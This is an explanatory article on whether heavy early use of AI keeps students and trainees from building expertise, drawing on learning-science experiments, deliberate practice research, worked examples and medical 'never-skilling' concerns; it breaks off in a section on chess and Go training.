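# Does early and heavy use of AI keep people from becoming experts?

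## Expertise, learning and how AI's effect is measured

Researchers in psychology, education, medicine and economics study how artificial intelligence (AI) affects expertise. The question became pressing when chatbots began to write essays, answer exam questions and produce working computer programs on request. The concern is greatest for people at the start of their training or career. A student or new employee who gives much of the work to an AI system may finish it faster and better but miss the practice through which earlier generations learned the job. Researchers test this with experiments based on a few distinctions that psychologists drew decades before these chatbots existed.

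### What expertise is

Expertise is the skill and knowledge a person builds over years in one field, which let them reliably judge and solve problems in that field. A radiologist, for example, has expertise in reading X-rays but not in electrical wiring.

Expertise differs from general intelligence because it is confined to one field. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) uses the usual definitions of the two parts into which psychologists commonly split general ability. Fluid intelligence is reasoning in new situations with little help from acquired knowledge. It peaks in early adulthood and then declines. Crystallised intelligence is the knowledge and skill that come from learning and experience, and it holds steady or keeps growing into old age. Expertise is a form of crystallised intelligence. A clever student can therefore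 leave university with sharp reasoning and no expertise, and evidence that AI slows the learning of programming or diagnosis would not show that it makes anyone less intelligent.

Expertise also takes more than knowing many facts. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* describes a physician's competence as a capability that grows through repeated problem-solving and correction. That growth is uneven. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that a clinician with long general experience may still meet a patient whose condition matches no clear "illness script", the mental picture of how a disease typically presents. With that patient, the clinician is closer to a beginner. Being a beginner therefore depends on the task, so the worry about beginners also applies to experts on some tasks.

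The quality of a legal memo that a trainee writes with a chatbot is a measure of assisted performance, which is what the person and the AI produce together. Unaided performance is what the person can do without AI, and it is the usual measure of skill. It removes the tool's contribution from the score, but it is only a stand-in for expertise, since a test takes an hour and expertise takes years. Assisted and unaided performance can differ because people who perform at a high level with AI are "basically borrowing skills from the AI", as Kevin Crowston, an information scientist at Syracuse University, said in Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (June 2026).

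### Performance and learning

Psychologists knew long before AI that people's performance during practice is a poor guide to how much they learn from it. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) reviews the evidence. It distinguishes performance, which fluctuates and can be measured during practice or straight after it, from learning, which is a lasting change in what a person knows or can do. According to *Mental Model of Human Learning* (Pan and Bjork, 2020), learning shows up as retention, meaning that the knowledge lasts for weeks, months or years, and as transfer, meaning that the person can apply it to situations unlike those of the training.

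The method of practice that produces better performance during training can produce worse performance later. In an experiment by Rohrer and Taylor (2007), which Soderstrom and Bjork describe, participants learned to find the volume of four differently shaped objects. One group worked through four problems on one shape before going on to the next, while the other worked on the shapes in mixed order. The first group solved more problems during practice, but the mixed group did better a week later. Shea and Morgan (1979) found a similar reversal with arm movements. People who practised one movement pattern at a time were quicker during training, but those who practised the same patterns in random order did better overall on tests ten minutes and ten days afterwards.

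Learning can also take place without showing in performance. Tolman and Honzik (1930) put rats in a maze every day for 17 days and gave one group no food at the end of the maze until day 11. Up to that day, these rats made as many errors as rats that never got food there. When the food appeared, their errors dropped immediately to about the level of rats that had found food there from the beginning, which showed that they had already been learning the maze.

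None of these studies involved AI, and knocking over wooden barriers is very different from drafting a contract. But with AI, as in these studies, a rise in performance during practice is compatible with more learning, less learning or the same amount. Performance with AI is even weaker evidence of learning, because the people in the volume experiment at least solved the practice problems themselves, whereas an AI-assisted score includes work that the tool did. A finding that AI improves beginners' work therefore doesn't by itself show that it helps or harms their skill.

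Learners' own reports are also an unreliable measure of learning. According to Soderstrom and Bjork, people often mistake smooth practice for learning, and so prefer methods that teach them less. A student's sincere report that a chatbot helped her understand a topic is therefore weak evidence until she shows that she understands it without the chatbot.

### Offloading and the loss of skill

Cognitive offloading means using something outside the head to reduce the mental work of a task. Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, give the examples of tilting the head to look at a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder for an appointment. People did this long before computers, with written lists and knots in handkerchiefs, and it is often sensible. Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025), in *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, note that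 a medical trainee who offloads rote chores frees working memory for harder thinking, but they are concerned about trainees who offload the harder thinking too.

Much therefore depends on what a person asks the AI to do. In delegation, which some papers call "automation", the AI produces the answer or does the work. In explanatory use, which some papers call "augmentation", the person does the work and asks the AI to explain things along the way. A student who pastes in a calculus problem and copies out the solution is delegating. If she asks why the second line of her own solution is wrong and then corrects it, her use is explanatory. Both count as "using AI" in a survey.

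Medical writers have supplied the vocabulary for what might go wrong:

- *Deskilling* is losing a skill one already had. It concerns trained people, such as a specialist whose eye gets worse after months of relying on software.
- *Never-skilling* is failing to acquire a skill because the tool did the work from the start. This is the beginner's risk.
- *Mis-skilling* is learning the tool's errors, as when a trainee accepts a wrong answer from a chatbot and remembers it as fact.

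Beginners are at risk of mis-skilling because they have little knowledge with which to catch errors, but *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* stresses that it can happen at any stage of a career, whenever someone adopts faulty AI output without checking it. Abdulnour and colleagues cite a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed wrong answers that a language model gave to clinical scenarios. The students who missed an error did not necessarily learn it, and only a later test could show whether they went on to repeat it.

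Sources disagree about who coined the terms. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* credits a May 2026 *Nature Medicine* article with coining "never-skilling", but Abdulnour and colleagues were using all three terms in August 2025, and *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* traces them to Berzin and Topol. The Next Web also reports that, according to the *Nature Medicine* article, there is no direct evidence of never-skilling from medical training, and the article's argument rests on learning theory and early results from other fields. Cottingham (2026), in *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education*, likewise found many warnings but little data.

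### The design of an unaided test

The standard experiment begins with people who lack a particular skill. Ideally, the researchers first test what each person already knows. They then randomly assign people to two groups, which study the same material for the same length of time. One group uses an AI system, while the other works without it but usually has a learner's other resources, such as a textbook or a search engine. Both groups then take the same test without AI. The difference between their average scores is the estimate of how practising with AI affected unaided performance.

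Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI differ from people who do not. *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* reports on a test of 15-year-olds run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Students who used AI for particular pieces of schoolwork, such as summarising texts or drafting, scored about 20 points lower in science than students who did not, a gap the OECD equates to roughly a year of schooling. AI may have hindered their learning, but struggling students may also be more likely to use it. Random assignment puts strong and weak students in both groups in about equal numbers, which makes a later gap much harder to attribute to differences that existed before the students used AI.

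The timing of the test matters as much. In an experiment by Bloom and Shuell (1981), which Soderstrom and Bjork also review, high school students studied French vocabulary either for 30 minutes in one sitting or for 10 minutes on each of three days. The two groups scored almost the same on a test immediately afterwards, but seven days later the three-day group remembered more. A researcher who had stopped at the first test would have concluded that the schedule made no difference. The better AI studies therefore repeat the unaided test after days or weeks. They also include problems that differ from the practised ones, to measure transfer.

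Few studies do all of this. A trial by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of the AI company Anthropic is typical of the short ones. They asked 52 software engineers to complete a coding task using Trio, a programming library that was new to all of them. Everyone could search the web and read instructions, and half also had an AI assistant. Minutes later, they took a quiz. The engineers with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. Because both groups could use the web, the trial measured the effect of adding AI to ordinary resources. The quiz came too soon to show how much either group would remember a month later. The Next Web notes that limit, along with the small sample.

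Whether 17 percentage points is a large gap depends on how widely scores vary, so researchers convert gaps into standard deviations (SDs). The SD measures how far scores typically are from the group's average. Suppose four students score 50, 50, 70 and 70. The average is 60, every student is 10 points away from it, and the SD is 10. When the distances are unequal, the SD is the square root of the average squared distance. In a large group with a bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of people score within one SD of the average. Many papers report gaps as Cohen's d, which is also measured in SDs.

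An invented example shows how assisted scores can rise while unaided scores fall behind. Two groups of students take a lesson on compound interest, and the standard deviation is 10 points on every measure.

| Group | Unaided test before the lesson | Score on practice problems | Unaided test after the lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI during practice | 40 | 75 | 57 |
| No AI | 40 | 55 | 60 |

During practice, the students with AI are 20 points ahead, or 2 SD, which is a very large advantage. On the final test, they are 3 points behind, or 0.3 SD. The average student in the AI group then scores higher than about 38 of every 100 students in the other group, compared with 50 if there were no gap. If scores were more spread out, with an SD of 20, the same 3 points would be only 0.15 SD.

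Compared with the scores in the left column, both groups improved, the AI group by 17 points and the other by 20. Neither group lost a skill, but the students with AI learned a little less of a new one. To detect deskilling, researchers have to test trained people before an AI tool arrives and again after they have worked with it for some time. The practice scores don't show how much students learned, because the AI group could have had the same practice scores and still scored 63 on the final test, which would reverse the conclusion.

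Even a well-run experiment of this kind covers only a small part of the time it takes to become an expert. Jolakoski and colleagues observe that existing studies mostly measure immediate performance and short-term retention, and that the effects of offloading over decades remain an open question. A gap after one lesson might grow as later material builds on it, or close when the student next has to work alone.

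### How common AI use is, and what people make of it

AI use is now common in education. OECD figures show that 46% of 15-year-olds in its member countries use AI chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. In a survey of 1,054 full-time British undergraduates, Stephenson and Armstrong (*New HEPI and Kortext Report*, 2026) found that 94% use generative AI to support work that counts towards their degree. AI use is less common at work. According to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 16% of US employees used AI daily in August 2026 and 32% used it at least a few times a week. Daily use reached 44% in the technology industry. Many people who start work in the next few years will have studied with AI for longer than their managers have worked with it.

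These figures measure how often people use AI but not what work they give it. In a Dartmouth (2026) survey of 1,003 US college students, 61% said they use AI to explain difficult concepts, and only 8% said they paste in its text with little editing. Half of those surveyed thought their fellow students do this, so the 8% figure may well be too low.

There are three competing views on how AI will affect expertise. Some people argue that beginners who hand over their work will not become experts, because skills form through effort, mistakes and memorising, and some obstacles that slow learners down ("desirable difficulties") improve memory later. Others, drawing on research into practice and instruction, reply that much struggle teaches nothing, and that beginners learn from clear explanations and from practice aimed at their own weaknesses with quick feedback ("deliberate practice"), both of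 which AI can provide. A third group accepts that some skills will fade but thinks people can safely give them up, provided that the tools are dependable and people can still direct and check them.

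## The case that handing over the work prevents learning

People in several fields warn that beginners who hand over their work to AI will not become experts. Oakley, Johnston and colleagues base this warning on the psychology and neuroscience of memory in *The Memory Paradox* (2025). In *The AI Expertise Paradox*, a February 2026 letter in Issues in Science and Technology, an economist and a doctoral student in education at Queen's University in Canada argue that young professionals develop judgment through "productive struggle" with methods, data and cases. In Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026), a university professor worries about an economy that stops producing experts. Medical educators have the more immediate concern that a doctor who never learned to reason about patients could harm them.

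Together, their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Experts rely on a large store of knowledge in their own memory, and not only on general reasoning.
2. People build up that store by attempting problems, making mistakes and recalling what they have learned. The effort is part of what makes the knowledge last.
3. When AI produces the answer, the learner skips the effort.
4. People who learned their field before they used AI can fall back on what they know. Beginners have no such knowledge.
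5. Beginners who delegate early will therefore be unable to judge whether the AI's work is right.

The evidence for these claims is uneven. Psychologists have shown many times that experts depend on stored knowledge, and that recalling something strengthens the memory of it. Whether AI removes the effort that learning requires depends on what people ask it to do. The conclusion that handing over the work prevents learning is an inference, largely from decades-old laboratory studies. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so nobody has yet gone through ten years of training with such a tool.

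### What experts keep in memory

Some of the best-known evidence on expert memory comes from chess. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that masters considered about as many moves as weaker players, or perhaps fewer, but the moves were better. The masters could also rebuild a position almost perfectly after looking at it for five seconds.

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the memory test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner, and found that the master's memory was exceptional only for the kind of position that occurs in real games. Each player looked for five seconds at a position of about 25 pieces from the middle of a real game, then tried to set it up from memory. The master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the researchers placed the pieces at random, the stronger players did no better than the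 beginner, and all three did worse than the beginner had done on the real positions.

Chase and Simon explained this by chunking. A chunk is a group of items remembered as a single unit, as a reader of English remembers "telephone" as one word rather than nine letters. Short-term memory, which holds what a person has in mind at the moment, has room for only about five chunks, so a master who remembers 20 pieces must be grouping them in fours or so. He can do this because he has seen similar groups many times and stored them in long-term memory. A beginner knows few such groups and has to remember the pieces almost one by one.

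Three players are a very small sample. Later experiments with more players corrected one result, showing that strong players have a slight advantage on random boards too. The large advantage on real positions is much more secure, since de Groot had already found it with other masters. But these experiments show what experts know, not how they learned it. Chase and Simon credited years of constant practice without testing that explanation, and a chess player can also pick up patterns by reading through other people's games.

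Oakley and colleagues argue that stored knowledge matters in the same way in schoolwork, contrary to the common advice that nobody needs to memorise what they can look up. People can keep only a little in mind at once, so a physics student who has to think about every step of the algebra has little attention left for the physics. With practice, the algebra becomes automatic as the knowledge moves from the memory system for facts to the system for habits and skills. A child who knows by heart that 4 × 3 is 12 can see at a glance that 12 ÷ 3 is 4. Oakley and colleagues expect a child who has always used a calculator to lack this feel for numbers.

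### How effort strengthens memory

Even a small effort can help people remember what they study. In *The Generation Effect*, Slamecka and Graf (1978) tested whether people remember a word better if they produce it themselves. In their first experiment, 24 students at the University of Toronto went through 100 pairs of words on cards. Some read both words aloud, for example "rapid" and "fast". Others saw "rapid" and the letter "f", and had to produce a synonym. The clues were easy enough that both groups said nearly all the same words. Immediately afterwards, the students tried to pick out the second word of each pair from a set of three. Those who had produced the words recognised more of them.

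The same advantage, which psychologists call the generation effect, appeared in all five of Slamecka and Graf's experiments, whether or not the students knew a test was coming. In the third experiment, it applied only to the words students had produced, not to the clue words beside them. If that pattern carries over to chatbots, a student who writes a question and reads the reply may remember her question better than the answer.

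Later research supports the effect but finds limits to it. Hirshman and Bjork (1988) call it "remarkably robust", but their experiments suggest that it looks larger than it is when the same people read some words and produce others, partly because they pay less attention to the words they only read. According to a passage quoted in Matuschak's *Generation effect*, people who read a whole list often recall as much of it as people who generated one. *A Generation Advantage for Multiplication Skill and Nonword Vocabulary Acquisition* also reports the effect outside familiar word pairs. All of these tasks are much simpler than learning to draft a contract.

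Recalling something has a larger effect and is closer to real study. In *Test-Enhanced Learning*, Roediger and Karpicke (2006) had 120 students read two short passages, one about the sun and one about sea otters, for seven minutes each. The students then spent seven minutes rereading one passage and seven minutes writing down all they could remember of the other, without feedback. Students tested five minutes later recalled 81% of the passage they had reread and 75% of the one they had tried to recall. Those tested a week later recalled 42% of the reread passage and 56% of the other, a difference of 0.83 SD.

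In a second experiment, 180 students spent four periods on a single passage and predicted, on a scale from 1 to 7, how well they would remember it in a week.

| What students did | Times they read the passage | Predicted memory (1–7) | Recall after 5 minutes | Recall after 1 week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read in all four periods | 14.2 | 4.8 | 83% | 40% |
| Read in three periods, then one recall test | 10.3 | 4.2 | 78% | 56% |
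| Read in one period, then three recall tests | 3.4 | 4.0 | 71% | 61% |

Students who read the passage about 14 times remembered much less a week later than students who read it three or four times and then tested themselves. Part of the gap may come from the extra time spent on testing, since a recall test lasted ten minutes and a reading period only five. Extra time cannot explain the result of the first experiment, in which both lasted seven minutes.

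This testing effect is good evidence that reading is a weak way to learn, and a student who has AI write her essay and then looks it over is mostly reading. But Roediger and Karpicke didn't compare people who used AI with people who didn't, and a student could also ask a chatbot to test her.

The psychologists Elizabeth and Robert Bjork use the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that slow practice down but improve later performance. Their examples include recall tests and mixed-order practice, the kind that helped Rohrer and Taylor's participants. A tool that makes work as easy as possible will tend to remove these difficulties.

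But the difficulties in these experiments were mild. Slamecka and Graf's students typically got only 6% of the words wrong, and Roediger and Karpicke's students could write down about 70% of a passage on their first attempt. Oakley and colleagues cite an estimate that people learn best when they get about 85% of their answers right. The research therefore supports effort that mostly succeeds, but it is poor evidence that a trainee gains from being stuck for hours. Oakley and colleagues also want teachers to explain clearly. They compare expecting a child to discover mathematics alone to putting her in a car and telling her to work out how to drive.

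### What the learner no longer does

BMJ's *Don't let AI steal your first thought* (2026) uses chest pain to illustrate the effort that AI can remove. A doctor first draws up a differential, a list of the conditions that could explain the pain. The list has to be broad. In a study of about 42.6 million visits to US emergency departments for chest pain, only 5.1% of patients had acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, and more than half had a problem unrelated to the heart. A trainee who writes the list herself has to think of the possibilities and commit to an order, but if AI always writes it first, she only practises checking it.

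Lin and Sohail's *Recalibrating academic expertise in the age of generative AI* points to writing, experimental design and the synthesis of earlier research. People become scientists partly by doing these tasks, and AI can now do a version of each. Programmers may also get less practice fixing errors. In Shen and Tamkin's coding trial, as The Next Web notes, the engineers without AI ran into errors and had to fix them, which is how people learn to debug.

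This happens only if the learner delegates the work, and the professor in the Brookings essay thinks that most do. The professor's students ask chatbots for solutions rather than hints, or for paragraphs rather than comments on a draft. The essay also gives a commercial reason to expect this to continue: a company whose chatbot answered homework questions only with further questions would lose its users to a competitor. The professor accepts that AI can teach well, and in some places already does, but doubts that many people use it that way. This is one teacher's observation, and students vary in how they use AI.

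### Judging an answer without knowing the subject

According to Oakley and colleagues, people notice errors because they have expectations. Someone who types 5 × 10 into a calculator and sees 500 is surprised because she knew roughly what to expect. Neuroscientists call the gap between the expected and the actual result a prediction error, and the brain learns from it by adjusting the connections that produced the wrong expectation. Someone who knows nothing about the subject has no expectation, so a wrong answer doesn't surprise her and she learns nothing from it.

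Oakley and colleagues imagine a nurse who never learned her multiplication tables. She enters a wrong number when calculating a dose, doesn't notice that the result is ten times too large, and gives the patient the drug. As evidence that people need some knowledge to use a reference source, they cite a 1987 study by Miller and Gildea in which children looked up unfamiliar words in a dictionary and then wrote sentences that made no sense. The children misread the definitions because they knew too little about how people use the words.

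Evidence from adults using AI is less clear than it first appears. The Brookings essay cites an experiment in which management consultants did about 19 percentage points worse when they used AI on a task it could not solve. They followed its confident wrong answers, which the essay attributes to their lack of knowledge in that area. But they had learned their profession before such tools existed. The result supports the claim that people need to know a subject to catch errors in it, but it also shows that training without AI doesn't guarantee they will catch them.

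The argument depends most on inference in its final step, from missing knowledge to a lasting inability to judge AI's work. This step assumes that people must be able to do a task to judge whether someone else has done it well. Rousse and Scapini agree that AI lets novices produce expert-level work while skipping the usual way of learning, and that many people now supervise work they could not do themselves. But they think people can develop a new expertise in directing AI, in stages. If they are right, a beginner who delegates may not learn the old skill but may still learn to supervise.

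### Why the harm could go unnoticed

Learners may not notice what they have missed. In Roediger and Karpicke's second experiment, the students who only reread the passage were the most confident that they would remember it, but they remembered the least. Psychologists call this an illusion of competence. By the fourth reading period the text feels familiar, and people mistake that familiarity for knowledge. A chatbot's explanation may have the same effect on a student, because it is usually easy to follow. Oakley and colleagues add that people who look things up often remember where to find the information but only roughly what it was, which is enough to make them feel they know it.

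Employers see only the finished work. If one junior analyst writes a memo with a lot of help from AI and another writes an equally good one alone, their manager cannot tell which of them learned more, and may well prefer the first, who was faster. The Issues in Science and Technology letter describes how this could distort careers. Universities promote researchers partly for the number of papers they publish, and law firms look at the briefs that young lawyers write. These measures used to be a fair sign of growing expertise, because people could not produce much good work without it. Once AI makes that possible, a young professional who takes the time to master her field may fall behind colleagues who don't. The letter calls it a paradox that the beginners whose output gains most from AI may be the least prepared to lead their fields later.

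The whole economy could also look healthy for years. The Brookings essay attributes most of today's productivity gains to people who became experts before AI, and so know what to ask and when to distrust the answer. As they retire, fewer people will be able to replace them, particularly if firms also hire fewer juniors. Rachael Bedard, a physician, writes in *AI made me a better doctor* (The Straits Times, 2026) that she is confident she has mastered what doctors do, and that AI helps her with a changing body of facts. She worries about her students and residents, who have not yet reached that point.

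The productivity research does not obviously support the Brookings claim. In the essay's own example, a study of about 5,000 customer service agents, novice and low-skilled workers became 34% more productive with AI, while the most experienced workers gained very little. The professor replies that the AI had learned the methods of the firm's best agents and passed them on to new ones, so the novices were borrowing other people's expertise. That is a reasonable explanation of the gains, but it doesn't show that the novices learned nothing, since someone who repeatedly sees how the best agents answer customers might pick up their methods.

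### The warning from medical schools

Medical educators have developed the argument furthest, and they call the problem never-skilling. The main statement of it is a May 2026 *Nature Medicine* article by Ke and colleagues, including Nan Liu of Duke-NUS Medical School in Singapore. According to Cottingham, Liu and his team propose three ways never-skilling could happen. AI may supply the answers, so that students never develop their own clinical reasoning. Students may also fail to learn when to trust AI and when to check it. They may also stop monitoring their own thinking and no longer recognise when they are unsure.

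Ke and colleagues use the term "false proficiency" for competence that a person loses when the AI is taken away. According to OnlineMedEd, they describe a trainee who "logs the hours but bypasses the mental work". Hospitals might not discover the problem until that trainee practises independently, because her work with AI looks like the work of a competent doctor.

As *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* explains, Ke and colleagues use the expertise reversal effect to argue that training is the time of greatest risk. This effect is the finding that guidance which helps beginners can become useless or even distracting once they know more. Their use of it is open to question, because the same finding implies that beginners benefit from guidance, and some of what AI gives them is guidance. The effect supports the warning only if one also assumes that students take finished answers from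 AI instead of help with their own reasoning.

Ke and colleagues acknowledge that direct evidence from medical training is still missing, and Monnerat's *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education* calls the concern "cautious but important". Evidence about trained doctors is also thin. Natali (2025) found no systematic evidence on how, when and for whom AI causes deskilling in healthcare.

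Liu and his colleagues nevertheless want medical schools to act now, by introducing AI in phases. Students would first have to show that they can reason without it. They would then practice finding and correcting its mistakes, and only later learn to work with it on patients' cases under supervision. *Flight rules for clinical AI* similarly proposes restricting trainees' access to AI in clinical care until they have basic competence.

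Laurah Turner, an associate dean at the University of Cincinnati's medical school, told Cottingham that she also sees skills decline when AI replaces mental effort, but sees signs of improvement when a tool demands effort from the student. Her school therefore uses AI exercises from the first year.

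## The reply from research on practice and instruction

Many psychologists who study practice and instruction accept that experts rely on a large store of knowledge but deny that this knowledge comes from struggle. People can work hard at a job for years without getting better at it, and beginners often learn more from studying a solution than from searching for one. On this view, what a trainee loses by handing work to AI depends on how much she was learning from it, which may be less than people assume.

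### Deliberate practice

Much of this research goes back to the psychologist K. Anders Ericsson, who studied how people reach the top of fields such as music and chess. *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer, 1993) distinguished deliberate practice from work and play. Deliberate practice consists of tasks designed specifically to improve a learner's performance. The tasks suit what she already knows, she finds out immediately how well she did, and she repeats the same or similar tasks while correcting her mistakes. Ideally, a teacher diagnoses her errors and decides when she is ready for something harder.

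Ericsson and colleagues use baseball to show how far work falls short of this. In a three-hour game, a batter may get only 5 to 15 pitches, of which perhaps one or two test a particular weakness. In three hours of practice with a dedicated pitcher, he gets several hundred and can work on that weakness throughout. People at work also stick to methods they trust instead of experimenting, because mistakes and missed deadlines have serious consequences. Experienced software users, for example, tend to use a small set of commands and never learn the more efficient ones.

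Long experience doesn't guarantee improvement. In the 1890s, Bryan and Harter found that Morse code operators stayed at the same level for long periods, although even very experienced operators could improve dramatically when a promotion required it. In another study that Ericsson and colleagues cite, typesetters with about ten years' experience improved their performance by 58% to 97% over 20 weeks in response to a bonus. Some of that gain may have come from trying harder rather than from learning. Both jobs also involved repetitive tasks where speed mattered, so the results may not apply to work that depends on judgment.

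A junior lawyer's first year is usually more like performance than structured practice. She gets contracts as clients send them, not in order of difficulty. She may not hear about a mistake for weeks, and nobody asks her to redraft ten similar clauses until she gets them right. If AI drafts most of the contracts, she loses practice, but much of that practice was poor.

Even on this view, learning takes effort. Ericsson and colleagues describe deliberate practice as tiring and not enjoyable in itself, and think people can keep it up for only a limited time each day. A trainee who delegates her work and does nothing with the time she saves gets neither kind of practice. AI could help her with the parts of deliberate practice that used to require a private teacher, such as choosing problems at the right level and marking her answers immediately. But she would have to ask for that help, and the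 marking would have to be correct.

### The dispute over how much practice explains

In Ericsson's study of violinists, the best group had practised for more than 10,000 hours on average by the age of 20, compared with about 7,800 for good players and 4,600 for the least accomplished. He and his colleagues concluded that differences in practice largely account for differences in performance and that talent plays little part, a theory that has prominent critics.

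Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014), in *Deliberate Practice and Performance*, tested that conclusion by pooling 88 studies with 11,135 participants. They calculated the share of the variation in people's performance that practice "explains", which is the square of the correlation between practice and performance. A correlation of 0.42, for example, means practice explains about 18% of the variation. They later corrected their figures and give the new ones in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (2020).

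| Field | Number of results pooled | Variation explained, as first published | Variation explained, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 11 | 26% | 24% |
| Music | 28 | 21% | 23% |
| Sports | 60 | 18% | 20% |
| Education | 51 | 4% | 5% |
| Professions | 7 | less than 1% | 1% |
| All fields | 157 | 12% | 14% |

The figure for professions is the most relevant to AI at work, but also the least reliable. It comes from seven results covering 321 people, far too few to show whether practice matters in law or medicine. The method of measuring practice also affected the results. In the original analysis, practice explained 20% of the variation when researchers interviewed people about their past, but only 5% when people or computers logged the hours as they happened.

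Ericsson objected that the analysis had counted many activities that were not deliberate practice, including competitions. Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, kept only the studies that met stricter criteria. They found that practice explained 29% of the variation in those studies, or 61% after they adjusted for measurement error. They called activities such as playing tennis with friends or simply doing one's job "naïve practice".

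Hambrick and colleagues reply that Ericsson changed his definition over time. In some papers a teacher has to design the practice, while in others the performers can design it themselves. In an earlier commentary, Ericsson had rejected 87 of the 88 studies, including several of his own that he had used as evidence for the theory. This is a serious criticism of the 61% figure, which depends on choosing the studies after the results were known. But the critics still call practice an important predictor of performance.

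The dispute has less bearing on AI than it may appear to, because it concerns why some people become better than others. If every trainee practised for the same number of hours, practice time would explain none of the differences in their skill, even if they had all learned their trade by practising. Hambrick and colleagues accept that nobody becomes an expert without some form of training and that training can produce enormous gains. They cite a student who could repeat 7 random digits at the start of an experiment and 79 after more than 200 hours of practice. The percentages in the table don't show how much less skilled a trainee would be with less practice.

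### Why beginners learn from worked examples

Cognitive load theory offers a reason why a beginner can work hard on a problem and learn little from it. The theory starts from the same memory limit that Chase and Simon used to explain chess masters' skill. According to *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (Kalyuga, 2007), an expert recognises the type of problem and knows what to do next, while a beginner tries one step after another and checks whether each brings her closer to the answer. That search takes up the attention she needs to notice the general method, so she may solve the problem and still not know how to solve the next one.

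According to cognitive load theory, studying a ready-made solution is a good way to begin learning, whereas the warning about AI is that such a solution takes away an opportunity to learn. A worked example is a problem that the learner studies together with its full solution. In the 1980s, John Sweller and Graham Cooper tested worked examples in algebra. Students who studied worked examples finished much faster than students who solved the same problems, and they then solved similar problems faster and with fewer mistakes. The benefit was limited to problems with the same structure as the examples.

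Later research supports the effect. *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023) pooled 55 studies, from elementary school to university. Worked examples improved performance by 0.48 SD on average, so a typical student who studied them would do better than about 68% of students who did not. The benefit was smaller when students were also prompted to explain the steps to themselves, which takes more effort. This is some evidence against the view that making study harder generally makes it more effective.

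The Learning Scientists' *Worked Examples* explains that students in a typical experiment of this kind alternate between studying an example and solving a problem themselves, while the comparison group only solves problems. The experiments therefore do not show that students can learn mathematics just by reading solutions. A student alternates in a similar way when she asks a chatbot to show her how to solve one equation and then solves the next one alone, but not when she pastes in the whole problem set.

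A worked example also has to show the method. *Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) found that people could learn to write better cover letters just by seeing one that AI had written, but warns that this may not apply to every field. Readers can see most of what makes a letter good, such as short sentences and a clear layout, whereas the final answer to a mathematics or programming problem doesn't show the steps that led to it. Chatbots can write out every step, but a busy user may want only the answer.

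### When help becomes a hindrance

Worked examples lose their advantage as learners improve, and can even hold them back. This is the expertise reversal effect, which Ke and colleagues used in their warning about medical students. Kalyuga describes a 2004 experiment in which he and Sweller taught coordinate geometry to 42 high school students. Among the half who knew less beforehand, those who studied worked examples finished 1.20 standard deviations (SD) ahead of those who solved problems, but among the half who knew more, those who studied examples finished 0.36 SD behind.

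The reversal can also happen to the same people over time. In an earlier experiment, 17 trainees learned to write equations for electrical relay circuits. Some studied worked examples, while others learned by designing their own circuits. At first the group with examples was 0.69 SD ahead, but after several training sessions it was 0.33 SD behind. Both experiments were small, so the sizes of these gaps are uncertain. The general pattern is more certain, because Kalyuga found it in many other comparisons, in subjects from chemistry to computing.

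Kalyuga's account again depends on attention. A learner who already knows the method has to compare the explanation on the page with her own understanding, which takes effort and teaches her nothing new.

The trainees in Kalyuga's experiments went from beginner to "advanced" within weeks, and only on one narrow type of task. The case for showing people solutions is therefore strong at the start of each new task but weakens quickly. If an AI system drafts every contract for a trainee for three years, she is still getting help that may have suited her first month. One remedy is to withdraw the help gradually, such as by using worked examples that leave out more and more of the final steps. A teacher can do this deliberately, but a general-purpose chatbot will usually supply the whole solution for as long as the user asks.

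### Attempting the problem first

Some researchers think that struggle does teach, as long as an explanation follows. The learning scientist Manu Kapur developed a method called productive failure, in which students first try to solve a problem that requires a concept they haven't learned. They usually get it wrong, and the teacher then explains the concept. The idea is that students who have used what they know and seen where it falls short understand better what the explanation is for.

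*When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works* (Sinha and Kapur, 2021) pooled 166 comparisons from 53 studies and found a moderate advantage for attempting the problem before receiving instruction. Differences in who is learning and what they are learning explain much of the apparent conflict with research on worked examples. Tech & Learning's *Study* reports that the advantage did not extend to second and fifth graders, and that starting with instruction worked equally well for procedures. Sinha gives the example of a student learning about standard deviation. She does as well with instruction first if she only needs to calculate it, but does better by first trying to work it out herself if she needs to understand why the steps work or use the idea in a new kind of problem.

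Prior knowledge probably matters too. A teenager who has to invent a measure of how much a football player's scores vary can draw on what she knows about averages. A child with no relevant knowledge can only guess, and cognitive load theory predicts that students learn least when they have to guess.

Research on productive failure gives some support to the advice in BMJ that doctors should think before they consult AI. It doesn't support leaving trainees to struggle without help, because all the students in these studies received instruction. The studies compared giving that instruction before students tried the problems with giving it afterward. A trainee who lists possible diagnoses herself before asking AI for its list is following Kapur's order, in which the attempt comes first. For a fixed procedure, such as filling in a standard form, she probably loses nothing by asking AI first.

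### The precedent of chess and Go

Chess and Go players already train with programs that play better than any human, and people still become very good at both games. A player can finish a game, ask a program where she went wrong, and replay the position until she understands the better move. This comes close to deliberate practice, because she gets immediate feedback on her mistakes and can repeat the position as often as she wants. It also follows Kapur's order, because she chose her own moves before she saw the program's.

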